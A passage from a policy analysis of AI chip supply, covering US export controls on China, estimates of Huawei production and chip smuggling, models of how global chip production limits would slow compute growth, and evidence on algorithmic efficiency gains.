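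SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with older machines that use longer-wavelength light. It exposes the same layer several times to make lines too fine for a single exposure. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects China to have no EUV machines of its own until after 2030, and expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a five-nanometre process before then.

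Huawei partly avoided this problem by using foreign factories. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, despite the controls. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found a processor from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Some of the output cited as proof of China's progress therefore came from Taiwan and South Korea.

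Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows where the memory comes from:

| Ascend chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 restriction took effect. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on smuggling and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

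That is very fast growth, but it may not bring Huawei much closer to Nvidia. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and its chips would do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so it would produce nearly 200 times as much computing overall. By 2028, CXMT's expansion should cut Nvidia's advantage in HBM to 11 times, but newer Nvidia chips should raise its advantage in computing per gigabyte to 9 times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing.

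Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the bandwidth of Chinese chips rose about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025 and that the gap with Western chips was closing. Bandwidth matters a great deal for running AI agents, and by Epoch AI's rough price estimates, Huawei's 950DT provides as much of it per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the total bandwidth of its 2028 output would still be only about 3% of Nvidia's.

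Export controls can keep a country far behind its rivals while its own capacity grows enormously, because even a tiny share of a fast-growing total can be a large amount. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. The whole world had the equivalent of 15 million in January 2026.

### Smuggled chips

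Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI computing. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing would come from smuggled chips.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts from court cases and press reports about chips that left the legal supply chain, then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000 chips. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The results are reassuringly close, although the evidence for both probably includes some of the same chips.

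Reported cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine tenths of them from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, only about 86,000 of which Nvidia found in the company's data centres. C4ADS (2026), a report from a research group that traces illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025 and concludes that public records almost certainly understate the diversion of chips. But most of these allegations have not been tested in court, and Megaspeed's missing processors may not have gone to China.

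The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10% and 80%, and the same set of known cases implies eight times as much smuggling at the lowest rate as at the highest. Trade figures provide independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it.

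Smuggling weakened the controls, but smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the original price, so a fixed budget buys only half to two thirds as many. Chinese buyers also get no official support for these chips, and they can't plan a data centre around a supply that an arrest in Singapore might cut off.

### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. In April he called the surrender of the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had an obvious commercial interest, but the argument makes sense, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips.

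Epoch AI describes how export controls could help Huawei improve its software, an area where Nvidia has one of its biggest advantages. AI developers push Nvidia's chips to their limits and find faults, which Nvidia then fixes. If export controls make Chinese developers use Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei gets the same help. Huawei has had limited success so far. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers there to help, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

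A Huawei executive went further than Huang and claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US curbs, according to Geopolitechs' 2025 newsletter item *Huawei Executive*. The claim is hard to reconcile with Huawei's output, which is below 4% of Nvidia's, or with its reliance on stockpiled Korean memory. Huawei also has good reason to make the claim, because it sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips.

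McGuire reads the same record as proof that the controls work. In December 2025 he wrote that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and, according to the two companies' own plans, would be seventeen times as powerful in 2027. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 were less powerful than its best chip of 2025. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its main constraint.

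But neither side can settle the matter by describing China as it is. The question is how much computing China would have had without the controls, which depends on three sources:

China's new computing = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production

Export controls on chips reduce China's legal imports and encourage smuggling. They also give Huawei more customers, which should raise domestic production, but the controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold production down. Huang could therefore be right that the chip ban helped Huawei, even if the controls as a whole left China with less computing power.

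The figures for 2026 favour McGuire. Huawei's entire output equals about 4% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei would have produced nothing without the controls, the assumption most favourable to Huang's argument, China would have had more new computing power without them if it had bought more than about 4% of Nvidia's chips. Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue. A 20% share of Nvidia's 2026 output would have equalled 4.6 million H100s, five times what Huawei will make.

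China might have bought much less than 20% of Nvidia's output, though. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he blames the shortage of chips. A lack of money may also contribute, since Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But even 10% would have been more than twice Huawei's production.

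Beijing's own policy complicates the comparison. McGuire thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a bargaining tactic, to get permission for better chips. But when Washington approved a much better chip, Beijing still kept hundreds of thousands of them waiting in Hong Kong. That looks more like an effort to reserve the market for Chinese companies. If so, China might have limited its imports even without American controls. Or Beijing may have decided not to rely on foreign chips because of the controls, in which case the lost imports are partly an effect of the controls.

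Huang's argument is much harder to dismiss over the longer run. The most useful evidence for testing it would be the investment plans that Huawei, SMIC and CXMT had before October 2022 and before the HBM restriction of December 2024. If they later expanded much faster than planned, the controls probably sped up their growth. The size of CXMT's expansion alone doesn't show this, because Samsung and SK Hynix expanded their HBM production at the same time without a ban to prompt it.

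Researchers could also compare AI chips with products that foreign companies could still sell in China, such as ordinary memory. If Chinese companies gained ground just as fast in those products, the controls were not the main cause of their gains in AI chips. China became the leading producer of solar panels and batteries without any foreign ban, so the rise of another Chinese industry is weak evidence that a ban caused it.

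The most direct test would be whether Huawei and its suppliers invested less during a few years in which the United States allowed chip exports and China allowed imports. The H200 policy might have provided that test, but too few chips reached Chinese customers. Even if more had arrived, Huawei's sales would not have revealed much, because HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make and Chinese customers would probably have bought them all.

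Selling China chips while withholding chipmaking equipment and memory would be a compromise. Huawei would have fewer captive customers and would still lack good factories. But China would get far more computing power, so the choice depends on whether one worries more about what Chinese developers can do in the next few years or about what Huawei can make in the 2030s.

### Cutting off one country or limiting every factory

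The controls reduced China's supply of chips, but there is no sign that they reduced world production. Sales of AI computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year while China was under restriction, according to Epoch AI. Chips were scarce, so buyers elsewhere bought the ones China could not.

According to Geopolitechs, Nvidia's sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for China, fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter in May to July 2025, but its revenue from data-centre computing fell by only 1%, to $33.8 billion. Sales of its other data-centre computing products must therefore have risen by about $3.7 billion, offsetting most of the loss. Nvidia also sold about $650 million of H20s outside China.

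Chip smuggling into China does not show that a world production limit would fail, though critics of such a limit sometimes cite it, because smuggling moves chips without making any. If inspectors enforced a world ceiling at the factory, they would count each chip before anyone could smuggle it. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that reached China did so in violation of American controls, but they would not have taken the world over its ceiling. Chinese companies that rent computing in Malaysia do not add to the world's supply of chips either. Smuggling would still matter under a treaty that also restricted who may own chips, since a country could secretly gather more than its share.

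Breaking a worldwide limit on chip production would require making extra chips, and China has so far relied heavily on foreign suppliers. TSMC made many of Huawei's processors, and Korean companies made much of its memory. Even in 2026, about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Under a worldwide limit, inspectors would monitor those foreign suppliers too, and the suppliers would have little to spare. The roughly one million Huawei chips with Chinese memory are each about half as powerful as an H100, so together they equal about 500,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's output this year.

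China's refusal to join would therefore weaken a worldwide limit on chip production only slightly at first, but more over time. If other countries froze production at the 2026 level and Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for China came true, Huawei alone would be producing between half and four fifths as much computing power as Nvidia by 2030. The scenario assumes that Chinese memory makers can equip their new factories on schedule, so the limit would be much weaker if it didn't also cover equipment sales to China.

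## How far a production limit would bend the curve

A production limit restricts how much hardware is added each year, but AI developers use the whole installed stock, which responds more slowly. The simple model below illustrates how much more slowly. It is not a forecast, because it assumes that past growth was perfectly steady and that the limit holds exactly.

Let *P* be the current rate of additions, in computing capacity per year. It has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, so the continuous growth rate *r* is ln 2.5, or 0.916. If chips never wear out, the stock *S* is everything ever sold:

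*S* = *P* / *r* = 1.09*P*

The entire stock therefore equals about thirteen months of production at the current rate.

Real figures come close to this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, up from 16 million three months earlier. The January 2026 count of 15 million was lower because it relied on Nvidia data that ended in October. Sales of four million in a quarter imply an annual rate of 16 million in the middle of the quarter and, if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 18 million at the end. At that rate, the stock at the end of 2025 equaled 1.1 years of production. Some of the agreement is luck, because the figures are so heavily rounded.

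### Freezing, halving or stopping production

Suppose governments freeze additions to the stock at today's rate. The stock then grows in a straight line, and after *t* years it is 1 + *rt* times its starting size. After three years it has grown 3.75-fold, compared with 15.6-fold on the old trend. The old trend would have reached 3.75-fold in about 1.4 years, so the freeze has put the stock 1.6 years behind. After five years the stock has grown 5.6-fold, compared with 98-fold on the old trend, and it is 3.1 years behind.

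The delay is shorter than the freeze because production, even when held at today's rate, nearly doubles the existing stock in the first year.

Because chips retire, the stock under a production freeze eventually levels off instead of growing in a straight line. If every chip lasts exactly five years, then after five years of the freeze the stock consists entirely of chips made at the frozen rate. That is 4.6 times the starting stock, a level the trend would have reached in about 20 months. The stock then stays constant, so each further year of the freeze adds a full year of delay.

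| Years after the limit | Old trend | Frozen, no retirements | Frozen, five-year life | Halved, five-year life | Stopped, five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 3.75 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 39 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 98 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |

If governments had frozen the rate of chip production at the end of 2025, when the world's stock was 20 million H100-equivalents, the stock would have levelled off at about 93 million at the end of 2030. On the old trend, the stock would pass 93 million around September 2027.

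Halving production also halves the ceiling, to 2.3 times the starting stock. Even this severe cut lets the stock more than double.

Stopping production altogether has little effect at first. About 85% of the stock is still running after three years, because most of it was new when production stopped. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the real stock even if chips lasted forever. In the model, they make up 84%.

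The sudden drop to zero in year five comes from assuming that all chips last equally long. In its older data on Nvidia, Epoch AI assumed that lifetimes follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5. On that assumption, about 73% of the stock would remain after three years without production, and 29% after five. The ceiling under a freeze rises only from 4.6 to 4.7.

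The computing power in use would keep growing for a few months after chip production stopped completely, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Installing the rest would have raised running capacity by 25% in the first case and 67% in the second.

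In the model, a limit that allowed only the replacement of worn-out chips, such as the ceiling in the MIRI treaty draft without its allowance for modest growth, would at first nearly shut down the industry. The chips that wear out in the first year were made about five years earlier, when production was far lower, so replacing them takes less than 2% of today's annual output. With steady output at about 22% of today's rate, the stock would temporarily grow by nearly half, then return to its present size and stay there.

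### How long AI chips last

The ceiling on total computing capacity under a production freeze depends on how long chips stay in service. Three to six years is typical according to You et al., while Epoch AI notes estimates from three years to more than nine.

Both ends of Epoch AI's range for how long chips last come from counts of hardware failures. Ostrouchov and colleagues studied 18,688 Nvidia processors in the American supercomputer Titan over six years and found that each processor averaged 2.9 years between failures. Engineers training Meta's Llama 3.1 model recorded 268 processor-related failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days, or one per chip every nine years. A failure doesn't necessarily destroy the chip, so both figures are lower bounds on its lifespan.

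Survival is a better measure. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of the processors in the coolest part of Titan survived three years. At six years, survival ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on how close the processors were to the cold air. He also traces the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to a social media post quoting an unnamed Google engineer. Newer chips draw more power and may wear out faster, but the evidence for a three-year physical limit is poor.

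A chip can also become unprofitable while it still works. Brightman estimates that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years (Fortune, 2026). He counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of its purchase price. Amazon's Andy Jassy, by contrast, told shareholders that the company's chips and servers have a useful life of five to six years (Fortune, 2026). By 2023, the large cloud companies had raised the lifetimes in their accounts from three or four years to six, according to theCUBE Research. But this is weak evidence of how long AI chips last, because the change came before most AI spending and longer lifetimes raise reported profits.

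Brightman's test is useful for deciding whether to buy a chip, but less so for deciding when to switch one off, because by then the owner has already paid for it. The owner gains by running the chip as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

The main reason to unplug a working chip is that a better one could use the same electricity. Goedecke cites a claim that Nvidia's B100 does five times as much work as the older A100 for twice the power. Under a production limit, owners would have fewer replacements and would keep old chips longer. Physical lifetime would then matter more than economic lifetime, which would raise the ceiling.

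Some old chips are already in heavy use. Fortune (2025) quotes analysts who say that Google runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. *On GPU Depreciation* (ornncompute) reports that Microsoft's Azure retired several types of Nvidia machine seven to nine years after the chips came out, though machines bought later were in service for less time. These examples don't establish how long chips last on average.

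In *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025), Bader estimates that a chip is useful for training models for 18 to 24 months, and then for running finished models for another five years. If that's right, counting every chip overstates how much hardware is suited to the most demanding training runs. But how long a chip stays useful for training also depends on the supply of newer chips. Under a long freeze, developers might train on hardware they would now consider too old.

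The next table varies lifetime and growth rate. The 3.3-fold rate is Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2022. The twofold rate is deliberately slow, below the 2.3-fold growth Epoch AI found in Nvidia's installed capacity from 2019. Each cell gives the ceiling under a freeze as a multiple of the starting stock, then the time the old trend would have taken to reach it.

| Growth before the freeze | Three-year life | Five-year life | Nine-year life |
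|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 2.4 (15 months) | 3.6 (22 months) | 6.2 (32 months) |
| 2.5 times a year | 2.9 (14 months) | 4.6 (20 months) | 8.2 (28 months) |
| 3.3 times a year | 3.7 (13 months) | 6.0 (18 months) | 10.7 (24 months) |

The ceiling ranges from 2.4 to 10.7 times the starting stock, but the trend would have reached it within 13 to 32 months in every case. If past growth was faster, the ceiling is higher, but the trend would also have reached it sooner. The main result is that a lasting freeze holds the stock at a level it would otherwise pass in one to three years, and this doesn't depend much on either disputed number.

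Chip lifetime matters far more if production stops. With a three-year life, 64% of the stock is left after two years and none after three. With a nine-year life, more than 99% is left after three years.

### Capping wafers or capping capacity

The limit discussed so far is on computing capacity. A limit on wafers would be much weaker, because designers keep getting more computing out of each wafer.

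If governments froze the number of wafers used for AI chips while the capacity from each wafer rose 1.4-fold a year, the computing capacity added each year would double every ln 2 / ln 1.4 = 2.1 years instead of every nine months, so growth would slow but not stop. The 1.4-fold rate is an assumption based on 2025, when designers got about that much more from each unit of packaging and memory. If capacity per wafer rose only 1.2-fold a year, additions would double every 3.8 years, and at 1.6-fold they would double every year and a half.

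A limit on the number of chips would probably be weaker still. The performance of the leading clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* grew 2.5-fold a year, while the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. Performance per chip must therefore have grown nearly 1.6-fold a year. Part of that gain can come from putting more silicon in each chip, which a limit on wafers would restrict but a limit on chips would not.

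The table ignores retirements. It gives the stock as a multiple of its starting size when governments freeze each quantity at today's level.

| What governments freeze | Growth of annual additions | Stock after three years | Stock after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | none | 3.75 | 5.6 |
| Wafers | 1.4 times a year | 5.7 | 13 |
| Chips | 1.56 times a year | 6.8 | 18 |
| Nothing | 2.5 times a year | 15.6 | 98 |

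All three limits would slow growth considerably, and their effects would be hard to tell apart for the first year or two. But after ten years, the stock would be about 10 times its starting size if capacity were frozen and about 77 times if wafers were frozen.

A regulator who can count only wafers could tighten the limit every year. If each wafer provided 1.4 times as much capacity as the year before, the regulator would have to cut the number of wafers by 29% a year to keep total capacity flat. The factories would lose more than four fifths of their AI business in five years, and the regulator would have to guess the rate of improvement in advance.

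A limit on capacity avoids the guess but requires a definition of capacity. Epoch AI uses peak 8-bit operations per second, and by that measure a TPU v7 equals about 2.3 H100s. Epoch calls the measure an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification. A law that used it would restrict training runs that depend mainly on arithmetic, but designers could still improve chips for AI agents by adding memory and faster links.

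### When the limit ends

A temporary limit can cause a short or long delay, depending on what happens after it ends. Suppose governments hold annual additions constant for three years and then lift the limit. At that point the stock is 1.6 years behind the old trend, ignoring retirements.

If annual additions then resume their 2.5-fold growth from the frozen level, they reach each later level three years late. Two years after the freeze ends, the stock is 2.6 years behind where it would have been without the freeze, and the gap keeps growing toward three years. The chips added during the freeze keep the stock's delay shorter at first, but their effect fades as new purchases come to make up most of the stock.

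The gap would shrink if quarterly sales of new computing capacity grew faster than the old trend after the freeze. In 2023, they grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. If they grew that fast after the freeze, they would return to the old trend in just over three years. That growth rate would be difficult to repeat, because the 2023 boom started from a small base and used production lines that had been idle.

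If companies stopped building fabs during the freeze, output might instead stay flat for another three years after it ended.

| After a three-year freeze | Stock five years after the freeze began | Behind the old trend at that point | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions jump straight back to the old trend | 86 | less than 2 months | none |
| Additions grow sixfold a year until they catch up | 22 | 1.6 years | none |
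| Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 9 | 2.6 years | 3 years |
| Additions stay flat for three more years, then grow 2.5-fold a year | 5.6 | 3.1 years | 6 years |

The first row would require fifteen times as much output overnight. A government could come closer to that outcome with the compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues describe, since factories would keep expanding while the reserve held chips back. The last row seems more likely after a strict quota that companies expected to be permanent. Past cases don't establish which row is most realistic. Disk storage did not catch up after the Thai floods, but manufacturers were free to rebuild.

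A permanent limit and a temporary one can look identical for years but lead to very different investment. If companies believe a freeze will end in three years, they have a reason to prepare sites and order equipment before it does. A government would make the freeze look permanent if it wanted the longest delay, or temporary if it wanted to be able to change its mind.

### A ban on new fabs

Under a ban on new fabs, owners could still refit old ones and divert wafers from phone and PC chips. They might also be able to finish fabs already under construction, depending on how the law defines a new fab.

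The AI computing capacity added each year is the number of advanced wafers produced, multiplied by AI's share of them and by the capacity each wafer yields. Suppose AI's share rises from 60% to 90% over three years, a one-time 1.5-fold gain, and capacity per wafer rises 1.4-fold a year. Suppose also that fabs already under construction would raise wafer output 1.5-fold a year for three years.

| Annual additions, starting at 1 | After three years | After five years |
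|---|---|---|
| No ban | 15.6 | 98 |
| Ban that spares unfinished fabs | 13.9 | 27 |
| Ban that also halts construction | 4.1 | 8.1 |

A ban on new fabs that lets unfinished ones be completed has almost no effect for three years. By then, additions of computing power are only about six weeks behind the trend, because the fabs under construction and the wafers diverted from other products make up for nearly everything the ban prevents. After that, growth comes only from improvements in each wafer and falls to 1.4-fold a year. By the fifth year, additions are 1.4 years behind the trend.

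Halting construction works much sooner and leaves additions 2.7 years behind after five years. It also leaves companies with half-finished buildings that cost billions of dollars, so they would fight it much harder.

The scope of the ban could matter as much as its date. If it covered only new buildings, owners could still add machines to their existing clean rooms, which a limit on installed equipment would prevent. A ban that covered packaging and HBM plants as well as processor fabs would affect AI sooner, because AI chips already use nearly all of the packaging and HBM plants' output.

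### Prices, evasion and early building

The model does not include prices. A real limit would make computing more expensive, and owners would respond by repairing chips they would otherwise scrap and saving their capacity for the most profitable work. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, even though supply was growing fast. A freeze could raise prices much further.

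High prices could also attract computing that the model doesn't count. Fortune describes a note from Yardeni Research about "distributed AI", which would link unused chips in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency-mining servers. Such networks can be slower than chips clustered in one place, so they are a poor substitute for many jobs. Still, some users could move their work to them, which would free up AI chips for others.

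Evasion is far less serious if it stays a fixed share of production than if it grows. If factories secretly make 10% more than the limit allows, the ceiling for a five-year chip life rises from 4.6 to 5.1 times the starting stock. Under the old trend, going from 4.6 to 5.1 times would have taken only about five weeks. But a country outside the agreement whose output began at 4% of the permitted total and doubled every year would match that total in under five years.

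The model also assumes that the limit takes everyone by surprise. If governments instead announced a freeze a year ahead and set it at the production rate companies had reached when it began, the limit would be 2.5 times as high, even if companies only kept to the old trend during that year. The eventual ceiling on the stock would rise from 4.6 to 11.6 times its size on the day of the announcement, and higher still if companies rushed to expand.

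Governments could avoid most of this by basing the limit on production before the announcement. Companies could still stockpile chips during the year of notice, but those chips would eventually wear out. On the same assumptions, the stock would peak at about 5.2 times its starting size and then fall to 4.6. The choice of baseline year would therefore change the long-run ceiling more than whether chips last five years or nine.

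## Whether slower hardware growth would slow AI

A production limit would restrict the number of chips, but AI also improves because developers learn to do more with each chip. If better methods accounted for most of the progress and needed no extra hardware, governments could slow hardware growth and AI would still advance almost as fast as before.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given AI capability. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If efficiency triples every year, an equally capable model will take 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP next year and 1.1×10²⁵ the year after. The name is slightly misleading, because better training data also raises efficiency.

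Effective compute puts hardware and methods into one number:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly 2- to 6-fold. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 59% of that growth (ln 5 / ln 15). If efficiency grows 6-fold, the share falls to 47%.

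| Growth of efficiency | Training compute's share | Time to a tenfold gain in effective compute | The same, with training compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 59% | 10 months | 25 months |
| 6 times a year | 47% | 8 months | 15 months |

On these figures, even a complete freeze on training compute would cut the growth rate by only about half. A limit on chip production would slow growth less at first, since developers could train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. But the calculation assumes that efficiency would keep growing at the same rate without new hardware, and researchers disagree about both what that rate is and whether it would hold.

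### How fast efficiency grows

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, which predicts a language model's error *L* from its size and its training data:

*L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*^*p* + *b*/*D*^*q*

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), *D* is the amount of data, and *L*₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants. The researchers let *N* and *D* count for more each year, and estimated the yearly increase that best fitted hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

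This method treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose writer worked on the estimate, says this assumption is clearly false and the true rate might be up to nine times slower. But other approaches have given similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of 4-fold a year and an estimate of 3-fold a year based on the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

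Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 tests. They then related capability *C* to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where each generation was trained with one set of methods. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

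The estimates differ widely between Llama generations, though. Llama 2 gives 4-fold a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. By the central estimate, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, compared with 0.55 units at the frontier.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much higher figures because it measures how quickly developers match what others have already done. For each level on a capability index, a MIRI researcher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with successively less training compute. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold. For one of the nine levels in that average, it fell 30,000-fold a year, and without that level the average would be about 25-fold.

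A commenter on the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The researcher removed both and still got 16 and 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The researcher's own forecast is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Developers who are catching up can train on the leading model's output, and they already know the goal is achievable. The MIRI figures are therefore useful for predicting how soon a dangerous capability would spread to people with few chips, but much less useful for predicting how fast the best models would improve if nobody could get more chips. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress in general is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

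Algorithms have also typically contributed 50–100% as much to progress as hardware in older fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, according to a survey by Grace cited in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Grace considered those figures optimistic, partly because people notice the problems on which progress is fast.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

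All these growth rates come from years when compute was growing too. In a forum discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter predicts that hardware restrictions will eventually stop being enough. Another replies that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared without cheaper computing, because researchers found them by trial and error.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where the gains came from by training small language models with and without various innovations and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate implies a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, far more than such small changes account for.

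Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. At an easy accuracy target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. At a harder target it needed 29 times less. Extending that trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives these contributions:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
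| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Other innovations studied | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

That is 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger training runs. Much of the apparently steady progress could therefore come from two inventions that became more valuable as compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at very small scale was only 76-fold, even after adding published estimates for better data. That is about 1.5-fold a year over eleven years.

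In a later experiment, efficiency rose at nearly the same rate, 1.57-fold a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained the combinations from scratch. Over the whole period, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. This supports Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Better data doesn't obviously require more chips, but Patel and Han point out that developers can filter a fixed supply of text only so far.

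Neither experiment comes close to the scale of a modern AI model. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters and extended the LSTM trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Both studies also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Patel and Han credit it with many of the gains of the past two years. Efficiency might therefore grow faster than 1.5-fold a year if compute were frozen, but probably not at its full historical rate.

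### Inventing a method and profiting from it

Inventing a new AI method can take very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each original paper used. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible even if no researcher had been allowed more than eight H100s.

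The hardware needed to develop a typical innovation has grown about 2.1-fold a year, and Barnett projects that it will reach roughly 1,000 H100s in 2028. But that is still a tiny fraction of a world stock of tens of millions, so a production limit would not prevent experiments of that size.

Barnett's figures are too low in one respect, because published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so developers have to try them at scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and other research, and less for final training runs. A chip shortage would presumably hinder a company that uses its chips this way.

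Still, Barnett and Gundlach et al. may both be right. Researchers invented the transformer with eight chips, but most of its benefit came when companies trained it with far more. If chip production were limited, researchers would keep inventing, but many of their inventions would bring less benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only while developers have enough training compute to use them.

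Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is somewhat in tension with the claim he made with two MIRI colleagues that their proposed chip moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on research.

### If research runs on compute

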